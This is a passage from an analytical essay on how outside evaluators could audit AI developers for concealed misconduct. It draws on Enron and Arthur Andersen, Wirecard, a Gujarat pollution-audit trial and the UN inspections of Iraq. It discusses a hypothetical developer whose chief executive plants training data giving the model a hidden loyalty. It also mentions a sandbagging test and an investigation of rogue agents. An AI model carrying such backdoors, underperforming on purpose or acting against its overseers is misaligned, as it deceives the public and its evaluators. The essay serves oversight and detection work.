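The rule is sensible when the company is honest. Engineers misremember things, repeat gossip and speculate about teams they don't work in, and a company can reasonably object to a casual remark appearing in a published report. Asking the company to confirm such remarks is an easy way to catch mistakes.

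A remark about an executive can expose the engineer who made it. Suppose one of the five engineers tells an Apollo researcher that the chief executive ordered a batch of training data. To get an attestation, Apollo would have to put the claim to the company. The chief executive would then know that one of five people had talked. If only one of them had spoken to Apollo, he would know who it was.

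He would refuse to attest to the claim, but readers would learn very little from that, because an innocent company would also refuse, since the claim would be false. Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something an employee said, but readers couldn't tell whether Apollo had found a crime or a rumour.

The auditor should therefore treat the engineer's remark as a lead, look for independent proof in the records, and ask for an attestation last, if at all. A good lead makes the search much quicker. If the engineer says which evening the batch was added, and the batch contains 2,000 examples, one person can read it in about two days, whereas six evaluators would need 35 weeks to read all 1,000,000. The auditor should already have the whole dataset, or ask for many batches at once, because requesting only that batch would identify the engineer almost as surely as the attestation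 would.

Claims about executives should also go to someone other than the executives. Transluce can take disagreements about access and redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive its unredacted findings. Sending requests for attestations to the committee too would at least keep the suspect from seeing them, provided that its members didn't discuss them with him.

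### An interview procedure

An auditor can take most of an interview procedure from financial auditing and fraud investigation. AS 2401, the PCAOB's fraud standard, lists interviews with staff in risky areas and unannounced visits among the possible responses to a risk of fraud. It also has auditors ask the people who process accounting entries about anything inappropriate or unusual. At an AI developer, the auditor would ask the people who handle training data. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners teaches investigators to begin with neutral witnesses and interview the suspect last. When the developer's leaders are the suspects, the steps might be as follows.

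1. **The auditor chooses the names.** She checks the full staff list against the permission logs. The company's suggestions can add names but not remove any.
2. **They meet off site.** The engineer leaves her company phone and laptop behind, and the appointment stays out of the company's calendar. No manager or company lawyer attends. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, and UN inspectors pressed for the same with Iraqi scientists.
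3. **The engineer can have her own lawyer.** The company pays into a fund before the audit starts, and the lawyer's bills go to an outside trustee. At $1,000 an hour, two hours for each of 200 engineers would cost $400,000.
4. **The auditor gives a warning of her own.** She explains who hired her, who will read her notes and what she can't promise. A court may be able to order her to hand the notes over, and she can't grant anyone immunity from prosecution.
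5. **Everyone gets the same questions.** The core list doesn't change after somebody reveals something, since a new question halfway through would show the later interviewees, and anyone they talk to, what the auditor had learned.
6. **The company never learns who said what.** The notes carry code numbers, the key stays with the trustee, and the report leaves out any detail that only one or two people could have known.
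7. **The auditor checks every statement against the logs.** Two hundred interviews will produce some grudges and honest mistakes. A date, a batch number or the name of a Slack channel gives her something to verify.

The questions should be easy for an innocent person to answer and hard for a guilty one to answer safely. For example:

- Which training run or batch of data in the past year struck you as unusual?
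- Has anybody asked you to skip a review, or have you seen someone skip one?
- Do you know of data, logs or checkpoints that used to exist and no longer do?
- Has anybody asked for the model to treat a particular person or organisation differently?
- Has anybody spoken to you about this interview?
- What should I have asked you, and who else should I ask?

OpenAI's current agreements fall short of the first two steps, because OpenAI has the final say over whom Apollo interviews, and Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises with devices the company supplies.

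### How many engineers to interview

Suppose the auditor picks 40 of the fictional developer's 200 engineers at random. She misses all five who know of the order only if they are all among the 160 she doesn't interview. The chance of that is

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32,

so she has about a 68% chance of reaching at least one of them. She can do better with good records. If the permission logs show that only 100 engineers could have touched the relevant data, and all five are among them, 40 interviews drawn from that group have a 93% chance of reaching one. The logs could mislead her, though, if an accomplice used a colleague's account.

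Reaching someone who knows is not enough, because she may say nothing. Suppose that each of the five would tell the auditor with a probability of 0.3 if she interviewed them, whatever the others did. That figure is only illustrative. The chance that somebody discloses the order is then about 27% with 40 interviews. With all 200, it is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

Interviewing everyone also protects the person who talks. When 40 random interviews include any of the five, they include exactly one about 61% of the time, and a chief executive who has seen the list of interviewees then knows whom to blame. If the auditor interviews all 200, the list doesn't help him identify who talked. The protection is limited because he still has only five people to suspect, but he can hardly dismiss all five, since that would leave five aggrieved people who know what he did.

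Speed matters too, because engineers will talk to one another. Six evaluators working in pairs, with four interviews a day per pair, would need about 17 working days to see everyone. Ten pairs could finish in a week, so extra interviewers may be worth bringing in.

The 83% depends heavily on the five engineers deciding independently, which they probably wouldn't, because they work for the same company and read the same news. If the company has just dismissed three people after they dealt with outside evaluators, each of the five becomes less likely to speak. In the table below, each engineer who knows still speaks with an average probability of 0.3, but their decisions become increasingly linked.

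| How the five decide | Disclosure with 40 interviews | Disclosure with all 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each with a probability of 0.3 | 27% | 83% |
| Half the time the mood is good and each speaks with a probability of 0.5; otherwise 0.1 | 25% | 69% |
| All would speak (probability 0.3), or none would | 20% | 30% |

Shared fear hardly changes the result of 40 interviews, because they often reach only one of the five anyway, but it removes most of the benefit of interviewing everybody.

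Engineers' silence is weaker evidence of innocence if they tend to speak or keep quiet together. Suppose the auditor starts with a 10% suspicion that the chief executive ordered misconduct, and none of the 200 engineers she interviews reports it. If the engineers decide independently whether to speak, she should lower her suspicion to about 2%. If they all speak or all keep quiet, she should lower it only to about 7%.

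She can get some idea of which situation she is in from the other things people tell her. Engineers at a healthy company complain to a sympathetic outsider about rushed deadlines, sloppy reviews and managers they dislike. If 200 engineers have no complaints, she should suspect that they are frightened or that somebody has coached them.

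## Who chooses and pays the auditor: Arthur Andersen and Enron

Good records and engineers who are willing to talk are of little use if the auditor doesn't want to find problems. An auditor who hopes to keep a client has a reason to accept weak explanations, and years of close contact can lead her to see the business as its managers do. The best-known case of such auditor capture is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, a Houston energy company. Enron was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001.

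### A client worth keeping

Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms and had audited Enron throughout the company's sixteen years. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The Congressional Research Service (2002) considered it an important question whether the consulting had compromised Andersen's independence. Andersen also did internal audit work, the checking that a company normally does for itself, so it was partly auditing its own work. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) blamed Enron's directors for allowing Andersen to do both the consulting and the internal audit work.

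The $52 million from Enron was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have survived losing the client. But Enron was by far the most important client of David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit. A firm's overall finances are a poor guide to its independence if the person who signs the audit depends on one client.

Andersen's staff worked from permanent offices inside Enron's headquarters, and Enron often hired them. Richard Causey, the chief accounting officer who oversaw much of the bad accounting, had come from Andersen. So had Sherron Watkins, the executive who warned Enron's chairman about it in August 2001. Working on site taught the auditors how the business ran, which is also the appeal of embedding evaluators at AI developers. But auditors who challenged a deal were challenging people they worked alongside, at a company that might later hire them.

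### What Enron hid and what Andersen accepted

Much of the misreporting involved special purpose entities, companies set up for a single deal. The rules at the time let Enron keep such an entity's debts off its own accounts if an independent owner controlled the entity and had put in at least 3% of its assets at his own risk. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that did deals of this kind with Enron. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), usually called the Powers Report, examined these deals for Enron's board.

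An entity called Chewco broke the 3% rule from the start, because Enron couldn't find an outside investor and financed it almost entirely with debt. Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, told Congress in December 2001 that Enron had hidden an important part of the arrangement from his firm. Powers and colleagues couldn't establish what Andersen had known. Andersen declined to discuss Chewco's structure with them and gave them only limited access to its working papers.

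They also found some evidence that Enron had promised in advance to protect the LJM partnerships from loss in three asset sales, which would mean these were not really sales. Andersen would not have found an unwritten promise in the accounts, but it might still have wondered why Enron bought back five of the seven assets it had sold to the partnerships in late 1999, and why the partnerships made a profit every time.

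Andersen saw and approved other deals. In 1999 Enron used an entity to protect itself against a fall in the shares of Rhythms NetConnections, an internet company. Andersen judged that the entity met the 3% rule, but later admitted it was wrong. In 2000 Enron created four more entities, called the Raptors, to offset losses on other investments. In a normal hedge, a creditworthy outsider bears the loss, but the Raptors could pay Enron mainly with Enron's own shares. When those shares fell along with the investments, the Raptors could no longer cover the losses. Andersen had charged more than $1 million for helping to structure them.

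Andersen had also found $51 million of errors in Enron's 1997 accounts and let the company leave them uncorrected, although Enron reported net income of only $105 million that year. Andersen considered the errors immaterial because one-off charges had made the year's income unusually low.

Enron's restatement cut its net income for 1997–2000 by $508 million, or 19%. Rhythms accounted for $103 million of this and Chewco for the other $405 million.

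| Matter | Effect on Enron's accounts | What Andersen knew | Would deeper access have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewco | Net income overstated by $405 million | Disputed. Andersen said Enron hid important facts | Probably |
| Promises to protect the LJM partnerships | Unknown | Apparently not told | Only if somebody talked |
| Rhythms | Net income overstated by $103 million | It reviewed the structure and misjudged it | No |
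| Raptors | Earnings overstated by almost $1 billion | It helped to design them | No |
| Errors in 1997 | $51 million left uncorrected | It found them | No |

The Raptors figure is larger than the Chewco and Rhythms figures combined, though it covers a different period, so one can't simply add it to the others. Most of the damage that Powers and colleagues could measure came from deals that Andersen had seen.

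Andersen rejected the Powers Report. Andrews (2002), in *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, called it a self-review that tried to shield Enron's leadership and board by blaming others. The charge of self-review had some basis, because committee member Herbert Winokur had been an Enron director since 1985, though Winokur took no part in the passages that judged the board. But those passages state plainly that the board failed in its duties, and Andersen's chief executive had admitted the Rhythms mistake to Congress.

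Access like METR's at Anthropic would help in a case like Chewco, where the company hides the facts, but not in one like the Raptors, where the auditor sees the facts and accepts the company's explanation. At the fictional developer, an evaluator might read all 250 suspect examples and still accept the chief executive's explanation that they correct a bias against his company's products.

### The retention meeting and Carl Bass

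On 5 February 2001, fourteen Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an e-mail that one of them wrote the next day, they talked about Fastow's conflicts of interest and Enron's dependence on new deals to meet its financial targets. They thought fees might reach $100 million a year, and they were comfortable with that amount as long as the types of services were acceptable. They decided to keep Enron. Powers and colleagues found that, a week after the e-mail, Duncan told the board's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed whether the disclosures about Fastow's partnerships were adequate and would give the accounts a clean opinion.

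The directors had received some warning. Duncan wrote by hand on a 1999 presentation to the audit committee that many of Enron's practices "push limits"; the note is among the exhibits from a US Senate hearing. Andersen told the committee that the accounting was high-risk but that Andersen was comfortable with it, and the committee seems to have focused mainly on the reassurance.

Carl Bass, one of the technical experts whom Andersen's auditors consulted on difficult questions, began objecting to several of Enron's deals in late 1999. Duncan's team went ahead with some of them anyway, and some of its memos said that Bass had agreed when he had not. Enron's managers learned of his objections and complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen removed him from work on Enron. Bass protested in an e-mail that Enron seemed to know everything Andersen's staff said about it internally.

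His removal is better evidence of capture than the fees, because the client objected to a sceptic and the auditor gave way. AI evaluators could guard against this with fairly little effort by publishing every request from a developer to replace a member of their team.

### The shredding and the overturned conviction

On 12 October 2001 an Andersen lawyer reminded the Enron team of the firm's document policy, which required staff to discard papers not needed for the final audit file. On 23 October, after the team had learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was asking Enron questions, Duncan told his staff to follow the policy. They shredded paper and deleted e-mails in large quantities until 9 November, the day after the SEC served Andersen with a subpoena.

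A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstruction in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The trial judge's instructions had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong or had a particular official proceeding in mind. The Court did not find Andersen innocent, and the case was not about the quality of its audits.

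The reversal of Andersen's conviction came too late to help its 28,000 American staff, most of whom had never worked on Enron. The firm's collapse also reduced the number of large accounting firms from five to four, so the government will hesitate to destroy another. The same problem would be worse with AI evaluators, because so few organizations could do METR's work.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

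Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a few weeks after the Senate subcommittee recommended several of the same measures. Each of the Act's main provisions on auditors addresses something that went wrong at Enron.

| What went wrong | What the Act did | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen earned more from other work than from the audit | Banned auditors from selling most consulting, including internal audit, to companies they audit | The audit fee itself can be worth protecting |
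| Auditors grew close to the client | Made the lead and reviewing partners leave an audit after five years | The firm can stay indefinitely |
| Managers had too much influence over the auditor | Gave an audit committee of independent directors the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor | Directors may not want bad news |
| Enron withheld facts | Made it unlawful for officers and directors to mislead or coerce an auditor | Somebody still has to discover the lie |
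| The profession largely policed itself | Created the PCAOB, which inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years | Inspectors see only a sample of audits |

There was less evidence for the ban on consulting than the scandal suggested. *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management* (Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, 2002) found more signs of manipulated earnings at companies that bought relatively more consulting from their auditors. But *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between consulting fees and auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail.

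PCAOB inspectors still find a lot of poor work. In 2023 they judged that the auditor had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits they examined, though they select many audits for being risky. The accounting firm KPMG obtained stolen lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and improved its files before the inspectors arrived. It paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle that case and another over cheating on staff exams.

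Above all, companies still pay their own auditors. But the Act funds the PCAOB itself through a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers, so no company can withhold money from an inspector it dislikes.

### Wirecard

European rules resembled the American ones by the time Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade, but that month refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm the existence of €1.9 billion supposedly held in trustee accounts at two Philippine banks. The banks said the documents for those accounts were false, and Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

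The Financial Times reported that for three years EY relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee instead of asking a Singapore bank directly about an earlier set of these accounts. EY blamed an elaborate fraud by several parties around the world and said that even robust audits may fail to uncover collusion. That is true, but asking a bank for a balance is among the most basic things an auditor does. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

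Rotating auditors and limiting their consulting work did not stop a company from supplying the evidence for its own claims. An AI auditor would repeat EY's mistake if she accepted the developer's account of which model weights a government was using when she could compare hashes of the weights with the government directly.

### A trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Its government made highly polluting plants hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. The rules already barred an auditor from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row.

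Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a trial with the regulator at 473 plants over two years. About half, chosen at random, kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made three changes:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was higher than the going rate.
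3. Other technicians revisited a random sample of plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements.

In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the differences between plants. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, whose owners had the most to fear from the regulator.

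Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year. They became more truthful at the plants assigned to them but kept misreporting at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The researchers made all their changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Re-checking would also be harder in AI audits. A second technician can check an emissions reading by measuring again, but the auditors in the British sandbagging test misjudged most of the models even though they were presumably honest. If a second team finds a hidden loyalty that the first team missed, the first may have been captured or just unlucky. One way around this would be to secretly include models with known hidden behaviours among an evaluator's real assignments, and pay the evaluator more for finding those behaviours.

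### Who pays AI evaluators

Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, has the kind of business tie to Anthropic that American rules forbid between a financial auditor and its client. Anthropic announced on 18 September, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. The two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes that relationship as promoting the use of Anthropic's tools in businesses. Accenture was once Andersen's sister firm, but it separated in 2000 and had no part in the Enron audit.

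The evaluators' open letter appeared on the same day as the announcement. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that the letter asked that evaluators not be owned or governed by frontier developers, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no reward that depends on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition, because it sells Claude, Anthropic's model, to its own clients, and a damaging report on Claude would make those sales harder.

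Anthropic said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It also said the deal was not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. In Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, said that evaluators are useful only if people can trust them, so independence is critical. When NPR asked about the conflict of interest, Anthropic did not respond and Accenture pointed to press releases that did not mention it. In Anthropic's favour, it has since given its deepest access to METR, an evaluator it does not pay.

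NPR lists several other ties that METR has disclosed, including free use of companies' models, an office building it shares with some AI company staff, and close personal relationships between METR's people and the companies'. METR acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing gave it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

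METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once described a looser policy, under which METR would accept donations from developers' employees, other than senior decision-makers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. NPR's more recent account suggests that METR has tightened this rule, which would be the right decision.

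Philanthropic funding creates a less direct and much weaker conflict of interest than Andersen's dependence on Enron. Redwood Research, which helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, has a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The foundation's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Donors who own those shares could lose money from a damaging audit. Redwood still published embarrassing findings about OpenAI, but evaluators should disclose when a major donor has a large stake in the company they audit.

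*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic who has worked with the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators claim to be independent of AI companies but are not. But finding anyone with no ties may be impossible. Robin Bloomfield, founder of a British consultancy that assesses system safety, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies.

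### Choosing the models, the dates and the questions

A company can influence an unpaid evaluator by deciding what she sees and when. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence requires more than not taking money, because auditors also worry about how an unfavourable report will affect them.

Time is the easiest thing for AI companies to cut from an outside evaluation. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed why. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. Daniel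 Kokotajlo, who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

A developer can also choose which models the auditor examines, and so leave out a version made for one government. According to thezvi, Transluce will work on models that OpenAI selects and can't publish results about models used only internally.

The choice of questions may matter most, because readers can mistake an honest answer to a harmless question for a finding that nothing is wrong. When OpenAI narrowed METR's assignment to one training run, the assignment no longer covered the internal incidents METR had asked to analyse. METR's assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 covered whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that it did not assess the model's alignment. Goodfire's findings at OpenAI are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi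 thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company has a reason to please it, and no rule on fees would address that.

OpenAI says developers and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing starts, disclose methods and conflicts of interest, and let the assessors decide the findings. OpenAI selected the training run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. This is a reasonable way to run a pilot with an honest company, but a guilty chief executive could avoid scrutiny just by keeping one subject out of the agreement.

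### A common fund

Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help start. If a thorough audit costs $5 million a year, the fictional developer would pay only 0.025% of its $20 billion revenue. But the Forum is an industry body founded by leading developers. If it also controlled the fund, the suspects would help decide who audits them. A compulsory levy like the PCAOB's would avoid this.

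If a common fund paid the evaluators, the company could still choose among them and bargain over access. In Gujarat, the plants also lost the choice of auditor. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world, and far fewer could examine a frontier model's training. With four qualified evaluators, a random draw would still give a developer its favourite a quarter of the time. But the draw would be open, and the favourite could not earn the next assignment by being lenient in this one.

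## What the UN inspections of Iraq show about auditing an organisation that conceals

An auditor whom the company neither chose nor pays may still face leaders who hide evidence from her. The UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq faced this for most of the 1990s, though they had far more power than any auditor of an AI developer is likely to get. They exposed a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied for four years. Iraq had since got rid of its weapons, but the inspectors could not establish this.

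### What the inspectors could demand

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Economic sanctions were to stay in place until it complied. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with the rest.

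UNSCOM inspectors could visit any site in Iraq without notice, declared or not. They could take documents and samples, interview staff, install cameras and photograph the country from the air. Iraq had no right to refuse, and a UN list of resolutions shows that UNSCOM could charge it for the work. Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, called this the most intrusive international inspection regime ever implemented in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* (1996).

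Iraq had to make its own declaration first. The Arms Control Association's *Relevant UN Security Council Resolutions* quotes the Council's demand for "full, final and complete disclosure". UNSCOM would verify what Iraq declared and then supervise the destruction of anything banned.

UNSCOM's inspectors left in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and Iraq did not let them back. A year later the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It too had a right to unrestricted access and could interview any Iraqi official, according to the Arms Control Association. Inspections resumed in November 2002 and ended in March 2003, when an American-led coalition invaded Iraq.

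### Four days in a car park

In September 1991 an IAEA team made a surprise visit to offices in Baghdad and found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them. When the inspectors refused to give up a second set, Iraq would not let them leave with it, and they spent four days in the car park, according to a United Nations chronology. The Los Angeles Times article *Iraq Ends Siege of U.N. Nuclear Arms Inspectors* reported that Iraqi soldiers eventually withdrew and the 44 inspectors kept their files, videotapes and film.

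The inspectors seized 45,000 pages that month. They got to the documents by arriving without warning, and kept them by refusing to leave without them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Sleuth Credits Allied Data on Iraq* reported that they were using the pages and what they had learned on site visits to list the companies that had sold Iraq parts for its nuclear programme.

UNSCOM developed a routine for such visits. According to Tucker, inspectors took a roundabout route so that their Iraqi escorts could not guess the destination, told workers to stay until the search was over, and used helicopters to watch for anyone removing equipment.

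Iraq adapted by tracking the inspectors and learning to predict their visits. In its last full account of the work, *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM thought Iraq had worked out when and where some inspections would happen, which in many cases removed any risk of discovery. Sites in the north and south had several hours' warning anyway, because the inspectors had to travel from Baghdad. Most monitoring visits also went to sites that Iraq had declared.

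It is harder to surprise an AI developer, because an administrator can delete a folder from home in seconds. Even an embedded evaluator could reach the evidence too late unless an outside custodian already held a copy.

### Counting what went in

UNSCOM's most successful method was a kind of bookkeeping called material balance. The inspector adds up what an organisation acquired and subtracts what it can account for:

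unexplained amount = acquired − documented use − remaining stock − verified destruction.

UNSCOM used the method to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. In late 1994 it discovered that in 1988 Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria. Iraq said the medium was for diagnosing patients in hospitals and that the order's size was a one-off mistake.

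UNSCOM (1995) checked that explanation against Iraq's other figures. Iraqi hospitals used less than 200 kilograms of medium a year, so Iraq had bought nearly 200 years' supply of a product guaranteed for four or five years. Hospitals usually get medium in packages of up to a kilogram, because it spoils quickly once opened, but Iraq's had come in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Iraq also hadn't ordered the types that hospitals used most.

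Inspectors found 22 tonnes of the medium still in storage, which left 17 tonnes unexplained. Iraq said it had sent them to provincial hospitals, where rioters had destroyed all of it after the war, along with the paperwork. It said it had sent none to regions without riots. Nobody had resupplied the affected hospitals, although plenty remained. Iraq produced delivery documents, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

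In April 1995 UNSCOM told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of the bacterial growth medium it had bought to make biological weapons agents. On 1 July Iraq admitted making the agents, though it still denied putting them into weapons. The inspectors had forced this admission largely by comparing purchase records with Iraq's implausible account of how it had used the medium.

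UNSCOM's inspectors applied similar reasoning to equipment and people. According to Tucker, a factory at Al Hakam that supposedly made pesticide had a dryer that produced particles too fine to settle on crops but the right size to inhale. Iraq also declared that only 10 scientists had worked on biological research for the military. UNSCOM noticed no middle managers between the top officials and the technicians, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

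A material balance can go badly wrong if one of its figures comes from the suspect. UNSCOM warned that many of its balances relied on totals that Iraq had declared and nobody had verified. In July 1998 an inspector found a document showing that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had claimed. Iraqi officials took the document back. If the document was right, UNSCOM had started its count of the remaining chemical weapons from the wrong figure.

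Data lineage lets an auditor do something similar at an AI developer, by comparing the training examples that outside suppliers delivered with those the company used, rejected or still holds. She can also check whether the data fits its stated purpose. For example, if the chief executive says that a batch corrects a bias against the company's products, that would not explain why its examples favour the company only when a government office is asking.

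The comparison has limits because data is easy to make and copy. Iraq had to buy the growth medium from somebody to grow bacteria by the tonne, but one accomplice at the fictional developer could write the 250 suspect examples in a few days without ordering anything. If he added them to a copy of the dataset and trained the model on that copy, the official record would still balance, and the auditor would have to replay the training to find the difference.

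### A defector and a chicken house

General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, had run Iraq's banned weapons programmes for long periods. On 7 August 1995 he left Baghdad for Jordan, which gave him asylum. UNSCOM's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) describes what followed.

Within a week, the Iraqi government told UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, in a letter that Hussein Kamel had ordered staff to hide important information. On 17 August officials admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, as Ekéus was leaving the country, they sent him to a farm they said belonged to Hussein Kamel. In a locked chicken house his team found boxes containing well over half a million pages, along with microfiches, computer disks and prohibited missile parts.

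Ekéus met Hussein Kamel only after these disclosures, on his way home through Jordan. The Iraqi government had apparently made them because it expected Kamel to talk. An AI developer's leaders might also disclose what they had hidden if an accomplice resigned and hired a lawyer.

A company's leaders might also blame all the concealment on someone who has left. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said Hussein Kamel had hidden the information without the senior leadership's knowledge. UNSCOM later reported that a high-level committee that included Aziz had decided in 1991 to declare only some of the weapons. An Iraqi general also told UNSCOM that Hussein Kamel was not among those who made such decisions. The auditor of the fictional developer should be suspicious if the chief executive blames an engineer who has just left.

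The half a million pages turned out to be only a selection of Iraq's records, and most concerned the nuclear programme. They included nothing from the headquarters of the agency that ran the weapons programmes or from the Ministry of Defence, although officials' own statements suggested that the ministry's records were intact. Ekéus's staff noticed these gaps because they knew which offices must have kept records. An auditor who suddenly receives a large archive should likewise compare it with a list of the records the company must have produced.

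The papers also forced UNSCOM to revise favourable conclusions it had reported to the Security Council. It had generally reached them by taking Iraq's declarations at face value.

### Inspecting the concealment itself

UNSCOM eventually began to investigate how Iraq hid banned material and activity. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Iraq Concealment* quotes UNSCOM's finding that Iraq used a "systematic, centrally controlled mechanism" to do this. According to the Washington Institute, UNSCOM made this mechanism a deliberate focus in 1996, after Iraq resumed obstructing inspections.

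This approach made sense because an organisation that moves its secrets around needs people to do it, and those people may be easier to find than the secrets. But the Special Republican Guard, which oversaw the concealment, also protected the regime. When its soldiers turned inspectors away, the inspectors could not tell whether the soldiers were hiding a missile or protecting Saddam Hussein.

Attempts to inspect the Guard's sites led to stand-offs in March and June 1996. The Security Council responded by demanding immediate and unrestricted access, in a resolution reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolutions*. Ekéus then agreed to respect Iraq's "legitimate" security concerns in return for access to all sites, but Iraq continued to obstruct the inspectors. Iraqi officials complained that the new inspections had poisoned relations and revealed how Iraq protected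 its leaders.

A developer's security staff have a similar double role. They protect the weights from thieves, but a guilty chief executive could also order them to keep a dataset from the auditor. The auditor can avoid part of this problem by asking for records that contain few trade secrets. These would show who decided what she could see, who changed access permissions before she arrived, who ordered deletions and who briefed staff before their interviews. If the records show a deliberate cover-up, she can report it even if she never learns what the company was hiding.

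### Scientists who wanted a witness

Interviews were among UNSCOM's main methods, but Iraqi officials accompanied inspectors on site visits and videotaped the interviews. UNSCOM learned that officials had also rehearsed answers before the first biological inspection in August 1991. The following month, they showed inspectors a fake laboratory at Al Hakam and introduced a scientist as the plant's director, a post he did not yet hold.

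In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors an explicit right to interview anyone in private, in Iraq or abroad. Few scientists accepted at first. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council on 7 March 2003 that his inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and 10 had agreed on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. Those who refused typically wanted an Iraqi official present or a tape recording.

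A scientist with nothing to hide had good reasons to want his interview recorded or a government witness present. A recording would protect him if an inspector misquoted him. A witness could confirm that he had said nothing disloyal, whereas after a private interview he would have only his own word, and the security services might not believe him. Going abroad for the interview would protect him but not any relatives who stayed behind.

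These refusals were therefore weak evidence of whether Iraq still had weapons. An engineer who asks for a company lawyer to sit in on her interview may also be acting more from fear than from guilt. If she fears being misquoted, the auditor can record the interview and leave a copy with her own lawyer. If she fears retaliation, it would help to interview everyone.

### Inspectors and spies

The inspectors could go anywhere, but they needed help from national intelligence services to know where to look. Tucker reports that UNSCOM sent Iraq's declarations to about 60 governments for comment, and some replied with information about sites that Iraq had not declared. The United States lent UNSCOM a U-2 spy plane. A human source helped nuclear inspectors identify giant saucer-shaped objects in aerial images as magnets for enriching uranium. UNSCOM said it could not have understood Iraq's programmes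 as well as it did without outside information.

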